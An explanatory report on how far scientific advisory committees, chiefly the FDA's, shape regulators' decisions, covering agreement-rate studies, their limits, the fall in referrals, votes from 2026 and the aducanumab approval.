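# Do scientific advisory bodies change what regulators do about emerging technologies?

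## What scientific advisory bodies do, and how their effect can be measured

A scientific advisory body is a standing or temporary panel of outside experts that advises a public authority on science but does not make its decisions. Governments set up such panels because the officials who license drugs, limit pollution or fund research cannot be expert in every field they regulate. The panels go by names such as committee, council, board and task force, and their subjects include medicines, pesticides, vaccines, genetic engineering and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Britain has about 70 scientific advisory bodies, according to the Government Office for Science's *A review of the Council for Science and Technology* (2021). The United States had 1,021 federal advisory committees, both scientific and non-scientific, in the 2023 fiscal year, according to Stuessy and Marchsteiner's *The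 Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2024).

*Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) reviews the literature on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a medicine in the United States. It identifies four purposes for seeking outside advice: gathering information, transparency, credibility and accountability. A panel can make a regulator more credible without changing any of its decisions, so an agency's regard for its advisers is weak evidence that they alter what it does.

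### From question to decision

The authority that receives the advice usually appoints the people who give it. In the United States, the head of an agency chooses the members, unless a statute or the President specifies otherwise. In Britain, government departments fund the committees and supply their secretariats, and under the *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021) they should respect the committees' independence.

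The FDA has 34 standing advisory committees. For a typical meeting, agency officials set the agenda and write the questions for the committee. Members receive briefing papers two to three weeks ahead, and the agency posts them online at least 48 hours before the meeting. At the meeting, the company and the FDA's staff each present the evidence, members of the public may speak (usually for an hour in all), and the advisers vote electronically and simultaneously. Meetings often last five hours or more, but Daval and Kesselheim found that the advisers' own questions, discussion and voting usually get 90 minutes at most. The agency then makes its decision and does not have to follow the vote.

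Other panels give advice in different forms. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which advises the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), writes long reports that can include dissenting views. The federal vaccine committee votes on the exact wording of a recommendation. Britain's Council for Science and Technology sends the Prime Minister a letter, and the Prime Minister now routinely writes back. These differences affect how easily researchers can measure a panel's influence. A researcher can match a yes-or-no vote on a drug with the decision that followed, but it is much more debatable whether a government complied with a letter urging better entrepreneurship education.

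The law can bind a regulator more closely to its advisers through a duty to consult them before deciding and a duty to explain publicly any departure from their advice. The EPA has both duties when it revises national air quality standards. It must consult the clean air committee, and its proposed rule must set out the committee's main recommendations and explain any departure from them. The FDA has much more freedom and may approve or refuse most drugs without consulting a committee. When it does not refer a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee, it must give the company a summary of its reasons, which Daval and Kesselheim found is often a single sentence. When it does receive advice, it does not routinely explain how it used it.

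The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 sets the general rules for American panels. Congress passed it out of concern that committees had multiplied and were working without consistent rules or public scrutiny. Under the Act, a committee may only advise, its members must represent a fair balance of viewpoints, and its meetings and records must in general be open. The current regulations, in the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), require each committee to have a charter, which expires after two years unless a statute provides otherwise or the government renews it. A federal officer must attend every meeting and, except for presidential committees, approve the agenda. Members ordinarily serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them. Courts enforce the Act. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* reports that in January 2026 the Department of Energy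 lost a case over a climate report by five researchers whom its secretary had picked outside the Act's procedures. But the Act gives most panels little protection from closure. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* reports about 160 terminations in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with an average of 39 a year since 1997.

### Four outcomes, and the default

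A regulator can respond to scientific advice in four ways. Regulatory action is a decision with legal or practical force, such as an approval, refusal, ban, binding rule, funding condition, formal demand for information or fine. Delay is action that comes after a legal deadline, or years after the advice that supported it. No action means that the regulator leaves matters as they stood. Finally, the regulator can wait on grounds that the advice provides. The experts judge the evidence insufficient or want another study, and the regulator can cite their opinion when it postpones the decision. For years this can look just like delay from outside, although the regulator is following the advice.

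In 2014 the FDA asked its cancer advisers whether one trial of olaparib, a drug for ovarian cancer, supported early approval or whether the agency should wait for the results of another trial. The advisers voted eleven to two to wait, but the FDA approved the drug that year.

The effect of waiting depends on the default, which is what happens to a product or activity if the regulator does nothing. No company could sell the new drug olaparib in the United States until the FDA approved it, so inaction would have kept it off the market. But American farmers were already using the insecticide chlorpyrifos when the EPA consulted scientific advisers about its safety, and they could lawfully continue for as long as the agency left its permission in place.

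A panel's finding that "the evidence is not yet conclusive" therefore keeps a new drug off the market, which may delay a useful treatment, but leaves an existing chemical in use, which may prolong exposure to a harm. The default also determines who has a reason to press for an answer. A drug company loses money every month that the FDA delays, while a pesticide maker can profit from delay. The default also distorts comparisons of how often regulators follow advice. When a drug panel votes no, the FDA complies by doing nothing. When a chemicals panel warns of harm, the regulator has to write a rule, defend it against the industry and probably argue for it in court. A lower rate of compliance on chemicals therefore need not mean that officials respect their advisers less.

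### Why agreement does not prove influence

The easiest thing to measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the regulator's decision matches the advisers' recommendation. For the FDA it is high. But agreement is weak evidence of influence, which depends on what the regulator would have done without the advice. The agency and its panel look at the same trials, so if a drug plainly works, both will favour it, and the meeting may have added nothing.

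The agency may also have decided before the meeting and want the panel mainly for support, or it may shape the result by choosing what the panel sees. The FDA's leaders decide whether to convene a committee and what to ask it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, quoted by Daval and Kesselheim, notes that observers often see the agency turn to a panel when a case is scientifically or politically difficult, so the cases with a vote are not representative of all its decisions. The sample can also shrink quickly. The advocacy group Public Citizen counted 41 days of FDA committee meetings in 2024 and 15 in 2025. If an agency stopped consulting panels whenever it expected them to disagree, its agreement rate would be high.

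The wording of the question put to a panel also affects whether its influence can be measured. The FDA asked one panel what industry or the agency could do to help patients get medical devices designed for use outside the clinic, and hardly any later decision could contradict an answer to that. Daval and Kesselheim want every meeting on a discrete regulatory decision to include at least one "confirmable" question, meaning one whose answer the agency must visibly either follow or not follow.

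Advisers may also anticipate what the regulator wants. *The UK Government's COVID-19 Policy*, a study of Britain's pandemic advice, describes a relationship between ministers and scientists that depended partly on the scientists' willingness to follow the "rules of the game". If an adviser recommends only what a minister is ready to accept, the minister will adopt every recommendation, but only because the minister has influenced the advice.

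Agreement rates can also understate influence. A regulator that overrides a vote may still add a warning or narrow the permitted use because of something an adviser said. Publicity from a meeting can matter more than the vote, and agreement rates don't capture it. Two FDA committee meetings on the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) led to the first reports in the popular press of its link to heart problems, before the drug left the market in 2004.

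### Getting closer to the counterfactual

A better test compares the position of the regulator's own staff before the panel meets with the panel's vote and the final decision. This is possible at the FDA when the staff state a view in their briefing documents. The informative cases are those in which staff and panel disagree, because when they agree, the outcome shows almost nothing about the panel's effect.

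A high agreement rate can overstate a panel's influence, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a regulator takes 100 decisions and matches its panel in 90 of them. In 85, the staff already held the panel's view before the meeting, and the regulator followed it. In the other 15, staff and panel disagreed, and the regulator sided with the panel in five. The agreement rate is 90 per cent, but the panel prevailed in only a third of the cases where it disagreed with staff. The one-third figure is also an imperfect measure of influence. The senior official who signs the decision may never have shared the staff's view, and new data may arrive after the meeting. The panel may also have an effect before anyone votes, because staff who expect hard questions in public may write a more cautious document.

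Researchers can also compare similar decisions taken with and without a panel. Similar decisions are hard to find, because agencies do not pick cases for review at random. The Regulatory Review's *The Benefits of Public Advisory Committees at the FDA* summarises how Susan Moffitt, a political scientist at Brown University, dealt with this problem in an analysis of new drugs that the FDA approved from 1986 to 2009. She first found that "priority" drugs, the innovative ones whose effects may be uncertain, were substantially more likely than others to get a committee review before approval. She then recorded whether each drug, once on the market, needed a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on an American drug label) or prompted a safety alert.

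Her main finding concerns conflicts of interest, meaning financial or professional ties that could bias an adviser's judgement. The FDA can grant a waiver that lets an adviser with such a tie take part. Drugs that went before committees without conflicted members were far less likely to need a new boxed warning or cause a safety alert than those whose committees had them. Moffitt concluded that public advice can improve drug safety when few advisers have conflicts, though she called it "only a partial antidote" to the agency's problems and acknowledged that the number of committees was small.

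This approach measures the safety of drugs in use, which people care about, whereas an agreement rate measures only whether two bodies said the same thing. But it does not show what caused the difference. The FDA grants waivers when it needs a particular person's expertise, and that need is probably greatest for unusual drugs in small specialties, where nearly every expert has worked with the manufacturer. Such drugs might cause more unexpected problems after approval regardless of who reviewed them. A change in the law would give a cleaner comparison. In 1976 Congress required the FDA to consult advisers on most decisions about medical devices, and in 1990 it dropped the requirement. Decisions before and after 1990 could be compared because Congress, not the agency, changed the rule, although much else about devices also changed in those years.

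Tracing documents is slower, but it can show how a piece of advice moved through government. The researcher follows a recommendation through minutes, drafts, letters and interviews and looks for the point where someone's position changed. *The UK Government's COVID-19 Policy* used the minutes and papers of the government's emergency science group, together with evidence to parliamentary committees, and found high consistency between the group's advice and what ministers did. That consistency does not show that the advice changed ministers' decisions, but the documents add useful context, because they show that ministers relied on a few trusted advisers and ignored or excluded many other sources.

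The Government Office for Science tried the method on three letters that the Council for Science and Technology sent between 2016 and 2018, and interviewed 24 people who had helped to write, receive or implement them. The government enacted every recommendation in a 2018 letter on governing new technology, and a white paper the next year cited the Council. It enacted three of the four recommendations in a letter on technology for social care. A letter on entrepreneurship education had mixed results. Interviewees attributed the differences to factors such as how specific a recommendation was, whether anyone in government was responsible for it, and whether the Council followed it up. The white paper's citation is stronger evidence of influence than a similarity between advice and policy, although a citation can also be a courtesy. The Government Office for Science also houses the Council's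 secretariat, whose records of "traction" helped to select the cases. The review described the evidence on whether such committees are effective as weak.

### What British advisers report

Researchers can also ask the advisers. *Politicians in white coats?* (*Public Policy and Administration*, 2018) reports a 2015 survey of members of 46 British scientific committees. The survey went to 565 working addresses and drew 338 valid responses (60 per cent). It tested three accounts of what such committees do. In the traditional account, scientists supply the science and leave the policy to others. In the second, scientists, officials and interest groups bargain over policy within the committee. In the third, the committee exists to legitimise what the government has already decided.

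Respondents' accounts of the discussions fit the traditional picture better than they fit bargaining, although the committees' membership would allow for bargaining. Only 31 per cent of the scientists sat on committees made up wholly of scientists, and 38 per cent of all respondents had civil servants as fellow members. But just 15 per cent of the scientists agreed that their advice had to consider what was politically feasible, and 73 per cent disagreed. The share who agreed was 11 per cent among life scientists and 37 per cent among social scientists. Fourteen per cent of respondents thought that civil servants had a significant impact on the committee's decisions more than half the time, and 37 per cent thought they never did. One respondent described civil servants as "very skilled" at guiding the group towards decisions that would not trouble the government. Another called the secretariat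 "influential but neutral".

Most members believed that their work had an effect: 46 per cent said the government followed their committee's advice always or nearly always, and another 39 per cent said it did so more than half the time. The variation within those figures is more useful than the total. Scientists were likelier to say the government always followed their advice under certain conditions:

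| Condition | Condition met | Condition not met |
|---|---|---|
| Specific cases are a major part of the work (against no casework) | 56% | 33% |
| The science involves little uncertainty | 59% | 38% |

Committees that nearly always reached consensus also reported more success than those that reached it less often (52 per cent against 26 per cent). Committees on emerging technologies tend to fall into the groups that reported less success, because the science is unsettled and the questions are broad.

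*Politicians in white coats?* concludes that the traditional model "holds up rather well". This is persuasive evidence about how committees conduct their business, since more of the several hundred insiders would probably have noticed steering if it were routine. It is much weaker evidence of influence. "The government followed our advice" reflects how often advisers remember government decisions matching their advice, and people who give up a day or more a month to a committee have reason to believe the time was well spent. Much of the work also concerns low-profile subjects, such as human reactions to veterinary medicines, where a minister has little motive to resist the advice.

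Selection could also bias the results in the committees' favour. The government appoints most members and may prefer people likely to support its policy. It can also close awkward committees, which a survey of existing committees will then miss. Britain's Badger Panel, which oversaw a contested cull meant to reduce tuberculosis in cattle, included conservationists as well as scientists and vets, and struggled to agree. The government disbanded it in 2003, twelve years before the survey went out.

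## How often the US drug regulator follows its advisers

The main studies found that the FDA agreed with its advisory committees between 78 and 88 per cent of the time. Over the same years, however, it consulted them on a shrinking share of new drugs.

### From invitation to decision

The FDA's review division, the group of staff handling an application, usually decides whether to hold an advisory meeting, according to Relias Media's *More Transparency Might Bolster Trust in FDA Advisory Committees*. It may call one at any stage, even after a product is on sale, and typically does so when it has questions about safety or the data. The practice of consulting outside experts dates from the 1960s, when Congress had just told the FDA to check that drugs were effective as well as safe, and the agency lacked the experts to do it alone. Between 1966 and 1970, outside panels reviewed more than 4,000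 drug formulations. Daval and Kesselheim trace the present system, in which a panel gives a categorical verdict on a product, to that review.

The briefing documents come next, followed by the meeting, which includes a public hearing. About 15 advisers usually take part. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, a study of 88 meetings, found that half of the participants were temporary members, whom the agency can add for a particular meeting. This gives the FDA some control over who votes, but there is little sign that it made recommendations more likely to match the agency's decisions. Those decisions matched the temporary members' recommendations in 87.5 per cent of meetings and the permanent members' in 80.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

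The committee then votes on a question that the FDA has written. The agency sometimes asks whether the evidence supports approval, sometimes whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and occasionally whether it should delay approval. In 2019 it asked its cancer advisers whether to put off a decision on selinexor, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, until a larger trial had reported. An adviser who thought the drug promising could vote to wait without voting against the drug itself. The committee voted eight to five to wait.

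The final decision can rest on evidence that the advisers never saw. The FDA approved selinexor that July, and MedCity News (2019) reports that it relied partly on confidential early data supplied by the larger trial's independent monitoring board. One adviser objected that the agency should have waited until those data were public. Daval and Kesselheim note that when the FDA refuses a product, it does not respond to the committee's recommendation.

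### Why one study found 78 per cent and another 88

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, analysed 376 FDA committee meetings on drugs and medical devices that were held from 2008 to 2015 and included a vote. They chose one main question from each meeting and compared the majority's answer with what the FDA did. The two matched in 78 per cent of cases. According to Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, 271 of the meetings concerned new products, 78 concerned new uses for existing ones, and 27 concerned safety measures such as an added warning.

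Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied the 18 committees that advise the FDA on human drugs. The committees held 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021, but 82 involved no vote on a regulatory decision. The researchers also excluded ties, votes that a later vote replaced and a few other categories, which left 298 votes. By the end of November 2022, the FDA's actions matched 262 of these, or 88 per cent.

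The most obvious difference between the studies is the length of follow-up. Zhang and colleagues looked at what the FDA did within a year, so a drug that advisers backed but the FDA approved only in the third year counted as a disagreement. The later study would count it as an agreement. The FDA initially withheld approval from 48 new products despite a favourable vote, but later approved 29 of them. Counting those 29 as agreements would raise the agreement rate from 78 to about 86 per cent.

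But a longer wait can also reduce agreement, because the FDA eventually approves some drugs that its advisers opposed. In the data of Daval and colleagues, the two effects almost cancel out, with agreement on new drugs at 86 per cent after one year and 88 per cent by late 2022. When both studies are limited to new products and to one year, agreement is still lower in the earlier study, at 79 per cent, than in the later one, at 86 per cent.

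Much of that gap probably comes from the different years the studies cover. Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds* reports that almost half of the cases in which the FDA was stricter than its committee fell in 2008 and 2009, before the later study begins. Whether a study includes devices and which question it counts may also matter. For recent years, an agreement rate of about 85 per cent looks more reliable than 78 per cent. The study of temporary members supports this, as it found 85 per cent agreement between 2017 and 2021.

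### Yes votes, no votes and close votes

Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was stricter than its advisers after 23 per cent of favourable votes and more lenient after 19 per cent of unfavourable ones. It therefore followed "yes" and "no" votes at similar rates, 77 and 81 per cent. Daval and colleagues got a similar result for new drugs after one year but a very different one by late 2022:

| Votes on new drugs, 2010–2021 | FDA action matched after one year | FDA action matched by November 2022 |
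|---|---|---|
| Committee in favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Committee against | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| All | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced.

After one year, the FDA had mostly been stricter than its advisers when the two disagreed. It had not approved 22 drugs that they supported, and it had approved eight that they opposed. By late 2022, only five of the supported drugs remained unapproved, while 20 of the opposed ones had reached the market. Whether the FDA appears more cautious or more permissive than its advisers therefore depends on when the approvals are counted.

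When the FDA approves a drug long after a "no" vote, it is not necessarily rejecting the advice, because new evidence may have appeared since the vote. The median gap between vote and approval was 700 days for these drugs, compared with 74 days after a "yes". The FDA usually did not call the advisers back to judge any new evidence. It did ask again about six drugs, including the diabetes treatment dapagliflozin. Each committee changed its verdict to "yes", and the FDA approved all six. The eight approvals within a year of a "no" vote are the closest to plain overrides in these data, and they followed about one in eight of the "no" votes.

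In 73 of the 83 disagreements that Zhang and colleagues counted, the advisers recommended an action that the FDA did not take, at least within a year. The FDA was stricter than the advice in 62 cases, and in 61 of those it withheld approval from a new product or a new use. It was more lenient in the other 21, and in 12 of those it did not adopt, within a year, a safety measure that the committee wanted.

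One reason may be that the FDA can wait and ask the company for another study, whereas a committee has to vote on the evidence in front of it that day. Zhang also suggested, in an interview with BioWorld (2019), that the agency might be reluctant to take any new action because it wants to preserve its credibility.

The default should matter most for safety votes, because these concern products already on sale and the FDA has to act to comply. In the earlier study, the FDA departed from its advisers in 13 of 27 safety votes (48 per cent), compared with 56 of 271 votes on new products (21 per cent). Daval and colleagues, who used a longer follow-up, found that the FDA's action matched 23 of 26 safety votes (88 per cent), the same rate as for new drugs. The FDA may therefore be slow to follow safety advice more often than it rejects it, although both samples are small.

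Zhang and colleagues also found that the FDA was more likely to follow a committee's advice when more of its members agreed (p < 0.001). Two narrow votes fit this pattern. The FDA did not follow the eight-to-five vote on selinexor, and four years after advisers backed volanesorsen by twelve to eight in 2018, it had still not approved the drug. The FDA does not always follow large majorities, however. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab although no adviser had voted in favour.

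Clear evidence would lead both a committee and the FDA's staff to the same view, so a united committee is not necessarily more persuasive than a divided one. Zhang and colleagues found no association between the FDA's disagreements with its committees and press coverage, public speakers' statements or advisers' conflicts of interest.

### Agreement by chance

An 88 per cent agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because two bodies that usually say yes will often agree even if neither pays attention to the other. For example, if committees favoured 75 per cent of products and the FDA, deciding independently, approved 85 per cent, both would say yes to 63.75 per cent of products (0.75 × 0.85) and no to 3.75 per cent (0.25 × 0.15). They would therefore agree 67.5 per cent of the time.

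Agreement can exceed the 67.5 per cent expected by chance by at most 32.5 percentage points. An observed rate of 88 per cent exceeds it by 20.5 points, about 63 per cent of the possible improvement. Statisticians call this share Cohen's kappa. It is 0 when two parties agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

The actual counts for new drugs give a similar result. Committees favoured 147 of 207 drugs, and by late 2022 the FDA had approved 162 of the 207. If the committees and the FDA had decided independently at those rates, they would have agreed about 62 per cent of the time. They agreed 88 per cent of the time, which is 68 per cent of the way from that chance level to full agreement. The one-year figures give 69 per cent. A rough calculation from the percentages that Zhang and colleagues published gives only about half, so the two studies differ more on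 this measure than in their headline rates.

Kappa corrects for the agreement that arises because both bodies approve most products, but they also agree because they read the same trials. A kappa of 68 per cent therefore does not prove that the advice changed any decisions.

### The fall in referrals

Agreement rates cover only the decisions on which the FDA asked for advice. In a 2022 study, Daval, Sarpatwari and Kesselheim counted the new drugs that went to a committee before approval. Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, reports that the FDA approved 482 new drugs between 2010 and 2021 and had sent 114 of them (24 per cent) to a committee first. Public Citizen puts the share at 55 per cent in 2010 and 59 per cent in 2011. By 2021 it had dropped to 6 per cent.

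The drop reflects fewer meetings, not just more approvals. Meetings with a vote on a new drug fell from 26 in 2012 to eight in 2021, and drug committee meetings of all kinds fell from 50 to 18. Daval and colleagues suggest that the cost of preparing for meetings may have contributed, or that the FDA may rely more on its own reviewers and on industry experts. The pandemic may also have disrupted the schedule, although the agency had been holding virtual meetings since the pandemic began.

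Daval and colleagues found that the rate at which the FDA agreed with its advisory committees stayed fairly steady as meetings became rarer, with a low of 73 per cent in 2014. If the FDA had mainly been avoiding committees that it expected to disagree, the rate should have risen. This is only weak evidence against avoidance, because the FDA may also have stopped referring easy cases, which would have lowered the rate and offset any rise.

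The FDA appears to have avoided consulting its advisers at least once. In 2021 its vaccine advisers declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine for the general population. A few months later the agency authorised it without reconvening them.

Of the 114 approved drugs that had gone to a committee, 104 had received a positive vote and ten a negative one. The later study's 20 approvals after a negative vote include new versions of older drugs. Daval, Sarpatwari and Kesselheim want the FDA to publish criteria for sending a drug to a committee, so that the public can compare each choice with a standard. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, went further in 2007, after the withdrawal of rofecoxib. It recommended that committees review every drug with a new active ingredient, either before approval or soon after.

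The FDA's committees met sharply less often again in 2025. Public Citizen counted 15 meeting days, but that figure covers all of the agency's committees, so it is not comparable with the 18 drug meetings of 2021. In the summer of 2026, the FDA brought three contested subjects to its advisers in four days of meetings within six weeks.

### The votes of June and July 2026

On 18 June 2026, FDA advisers considered Moderna's seasonal flu vaccine, which uses the molecule messenger RNA (mRNA) to give the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein. They voted nine to nil that its benefits outweighed its risks for people aged 50 to 64, and all of them also supported it for older people (Alvarado, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*, 2026). The FDA approved the vaccine on 5 August, the last day of its timetable (ABC News, *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA seasonal flu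 vaccine*, 2026). The approval covers people aged 50 and over and is the first for an mRNA vaccine against seasonal flu (Reuters, *U.S. FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna*, 2026).

The FDA agreed with a unanimous committee, but the vote cannot explain why the agency changed its position. It had declined to review the application earlier in the year and reversed that decision before the committee met. The vote may have made the approval easier to defend, but one adviser called the data "very convincing", and the FDA might well have approved the vaccine without a meeting.

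The second case was deramiocel, a cell therapy from Capricor Therapeutics for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that progressively weakens the muscles, including the heart. The FDA rejected it in July 2025, then agreed to review a revised application. The agency's scientists were sceptical of the new data too. On 29 July 2026 the advisers voted nine to three that the results were not "substantial evidence" that the therapy worked, according to *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel* (Fidler, 2026).

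Capricor then amended its application, and the FDA moved its decision date from 22 August to 22 November (secwatch.observer, *FDA extends Capricor's Deramiocel PDUFA target date to Nov 22, 2026*, 2026). On 20 November the company announced that the FDA had rejected the application again. pharmaphorum's *FDA follows experts' advice and blocks Capricor DMD therapy* (2026) presented the rejection as the agency following its advisers.

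The decision matched the vote, but the FDA had already refused the therapy once without a vote, and its staff still had doubts. The agency also gave a reason of its own, accusing the company of "serious data integrity violations", including breaches of the rules that keep patients and doctors from knowing who receives the treatment, and changes to the statistical plan after the fact (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*). The vote may have strengthened the FDA's position against a company and patients who wanted approval, but there is little reason to think it changed the result.

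The peptide votes are more informative, because the committee disagreed with the FDA's staff. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and wellness influencers promote injecting them for purposes from healing wounds to losing weight, with little evidence. On 23 July 2026 the committee narrowly recommended adding four peptides to the list of ingredients permitted for compounding pharmacies, which make medicines for individual patients (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Three years earlier, the FDA had barred these pharmacies from using all four on safety grounds. The vote on two of them, BPC-157 and KPV, was eight to six with one abstention (RAPS, *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*). By the end of the next day the committee had backed six of the seven peptides it considered (RAPS, *FDA advisory committee backs two more peptides, rejects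 one for compounding list*). Semuels (2026), in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*, called a vote against the staff's advice "highly unusual".

The FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services, responded on 28 October with a notice that it did not intend to act against pharmacies or doctors who made six unapproved peptides, provided they met certain conditions. The six include all four from the committee's first day. Gounder (2026), in *HHS gave 6 peptides permission without proof*, notes that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., signed the notice and that FDA scientists had opposed the use of these peptides. RAPS's *HHS will permit compounding of six peptides ahead of formal rulemaking* explains that the department acted before the formal rulemaking that would put the peptides on the permitted list.

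The staff said no, the committee said yes, and the government sided with the committee, but this is weak evidence that the committee influenced the decision. Kennedy had supported wider access to peptides before the committee met, and has said that he has used some himself, according to NPR's *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides* (2026). The staff's view is therefore a poor guide to what the government would have done without the vote. The advisers may only have given Kennedy expert support for a policy he already favoured, although a clear "no" from them would have made that policy harder to defend.

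## Aducanumab: a drug approved against the advisers' vote

Aducanumab is an antibody that the American company Biogen developed to clear amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The FDA approved it in June 2021, seven months after its advisers found the evidence inadequate. Approvals so soon after a negative vote are uncommon, and this one is unusually well documented because congressional investigators later obtained internal papers from the FDA and Biogen.

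### Two trials, two results

In 2015 Biogen began two large trials of the same design, Study 301 (also called ENGAGE) and Study 302 (EMERGE), in patients with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. In March 2019 the company stopped both trials because an independent committee monitoring the data had concluded they were unlikely to succeed. Biogen then analysed additional data and announced that Study 302 had been positive after all, which Alzforum's *FDA Advisory Committee Throws Cold Water on Aducanumab Filing* says "shocked the field". Study 301 remained negative.

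FDA staff disagreed about what this meant. Billy Dunn, then head of the agency's neuroscience office, thought Study 302 might be "a home run", according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees that uses the drug's brand name. But in September 2019 an FDA statistician told colleagues that the data fell short of substantial evidence of effectiveness. Two near-identical trials had produced different results, and researchers had explained the difference using analyses they devised after seeing those results. If researchers try enough such analyses, some will favour a drug by chance.

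### The four votes

The committee met on 6 November 2020. The FDA normally writes its own briefing document, but this time it wrote one jointly with Biogen. It had done so only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. The statisticians received a draft two or three days before their comments were due.

The advisers could answer yes, no or uncertain to each of four questions. The wording below condenses the FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020). The first two vote counts come from BioSpace (2020) and the last two from Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*.

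| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed without regard for Study 301, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, a smaller and earlier trial, provide supportive evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Taking everything together, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

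The FDA did not ask whether it should approve the drug, but the fourth question came close, and nobody answered yes.

In its first question, the FDA told the advisers to ignore the trial that had failed, and they objected. According to Citeline's *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab*, they also complained that the joint document weighted the findings in Biogen's favour. An agency can influence a panel through its questions and papers, but this panel voted no despite both. It had help from Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, who told the meeting that there was "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing", according to RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*. The advisers were siding with one part of the FDA's staff against another, so simply comparing the panel's view with the staff's reveals little about the advisers'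 influence.

### Approval on a different measure

A company seeking ordinary FDA approval must show that its drug helps patients, usually in two good trials. For an Alzheimer's drug, that means slowing the loss of memory and of the ability to manage daily life. If a drug treats a serious disease and promises a meaningful advantage over existing treatments, the FDA can instead grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as a blood test or scan that stands in for the benefit to patients. The surrogate must be "reasonably likely" to predict that benefit, and the company must run a further trial after approval to confirm it.

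Lower blood pressure is a good surrogate because doctors know that it reduces the risk of stroke. The FDA's surrogate for aducanumab was the amount of amyloid plaque in the brain. There was good evidence that the drug removed plaque, but much less that removing plaque slowed the disease. CMS's *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Proposed Decision Memo* reports that autopsies find amyloid at levels typical of Alzheimer's in about a third of older people whose thinking was normal. Earlier antibodies against amyloid had also failed in trials. The FDA's own 2018 guidance to companies said there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that such measures predicted benefit.

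The advisers never considered whether plaque was an acceptable surrogate. Dunn told them at the meeting that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". Their third vote, the most favourable of the four, was on whether the drug affected the disease process, and an adviser could answer yes without believing patients would benefit.

The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees found that the FDA had considered the drug for ordinary approval for nine months before changing course in April 2021. On 7 April, an internal council of senior experts responded unfavourably to ordinary approval. On 26 April, the head of the FDA's drug centre and several other senior officials backed accelerated approval, while the head of biostatistics dissented, arguing that the evidence did not support approval of any kind. The FDA told Biogen about the change on 28 April and approved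 the drug on 7 June. It did not consult the council or the outside committee about accelerated approval.

Dunn explained the decision that day in a memo to the committee's chair, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (2021). He accepted that the conflicting trials left the clinical benefit uncertain, but wrote that accelerated approval was meant for such cases and that the FDA had concluded that plaque reduction was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. He also cited the "tremendous unmet medical need" of patients. The FDA later told congressional staff that it had also relied on data from two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, some of which had not been available when the committee met.

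New data can justify departing from earlier advice, but they are also a good reason to ask the advisers again. The full lecanemab and donanemab papers came out in March and April 2021, and the FDA could have shown them to the committee before approving aducanumab in June.

Even so, the vote may have changed the decision. According to Dunn's memo, the agency discussed the committee's doubts after the meeting, and those discussions led it to reconsider accelerated approval. If so, the advisers helped to turn an ordinary approval into a conditional one, with a confirmatory trial due by August 2029. In an agreement rate, the case would count only as the FDA overriding its advisers. The internal council may instead have prompted the change. The timing supports that explanation, since the FDA kept ordinary approval under consideration for five months after the committee's vote and dropped it within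 three weeks of the council's meeting. But the council met after the vote, and its members may have taken it into account.

### Resignations and a congressional inquiry

Three members of the committee resigned within weeks. One, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, who also co-wrote several of the studies of FDA committees discussed earlier, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Other advisers responded in medical journals. Caleb Alexander, who had voted at the meeting, told Healio (*Use of amyloid surrogate endpoint in Aduhelm approval sets dangerous precedent*, 2021) that an article he co-wrote had given many of the panel's members a chance to reflect on whether amyloid was a suitable surrogate, a question the FDA had not asked them.

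The chairs of two House committees, both Democrats, opened an investigation on 25 June 2021. Over 18 months their staff reviewed more than 500,000 pages. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019, including at least 40 meetings of a joint working group. The true total is unknown because the FDA kept no clear record, and the investigators found no official record of 66 of the calls and email exchanges. The group stopped inviting the FDA's statisticians in about October 2019, after they had raised concerns. While the two sides were drafting the briefing document, the FDA asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and move it into the company's section.

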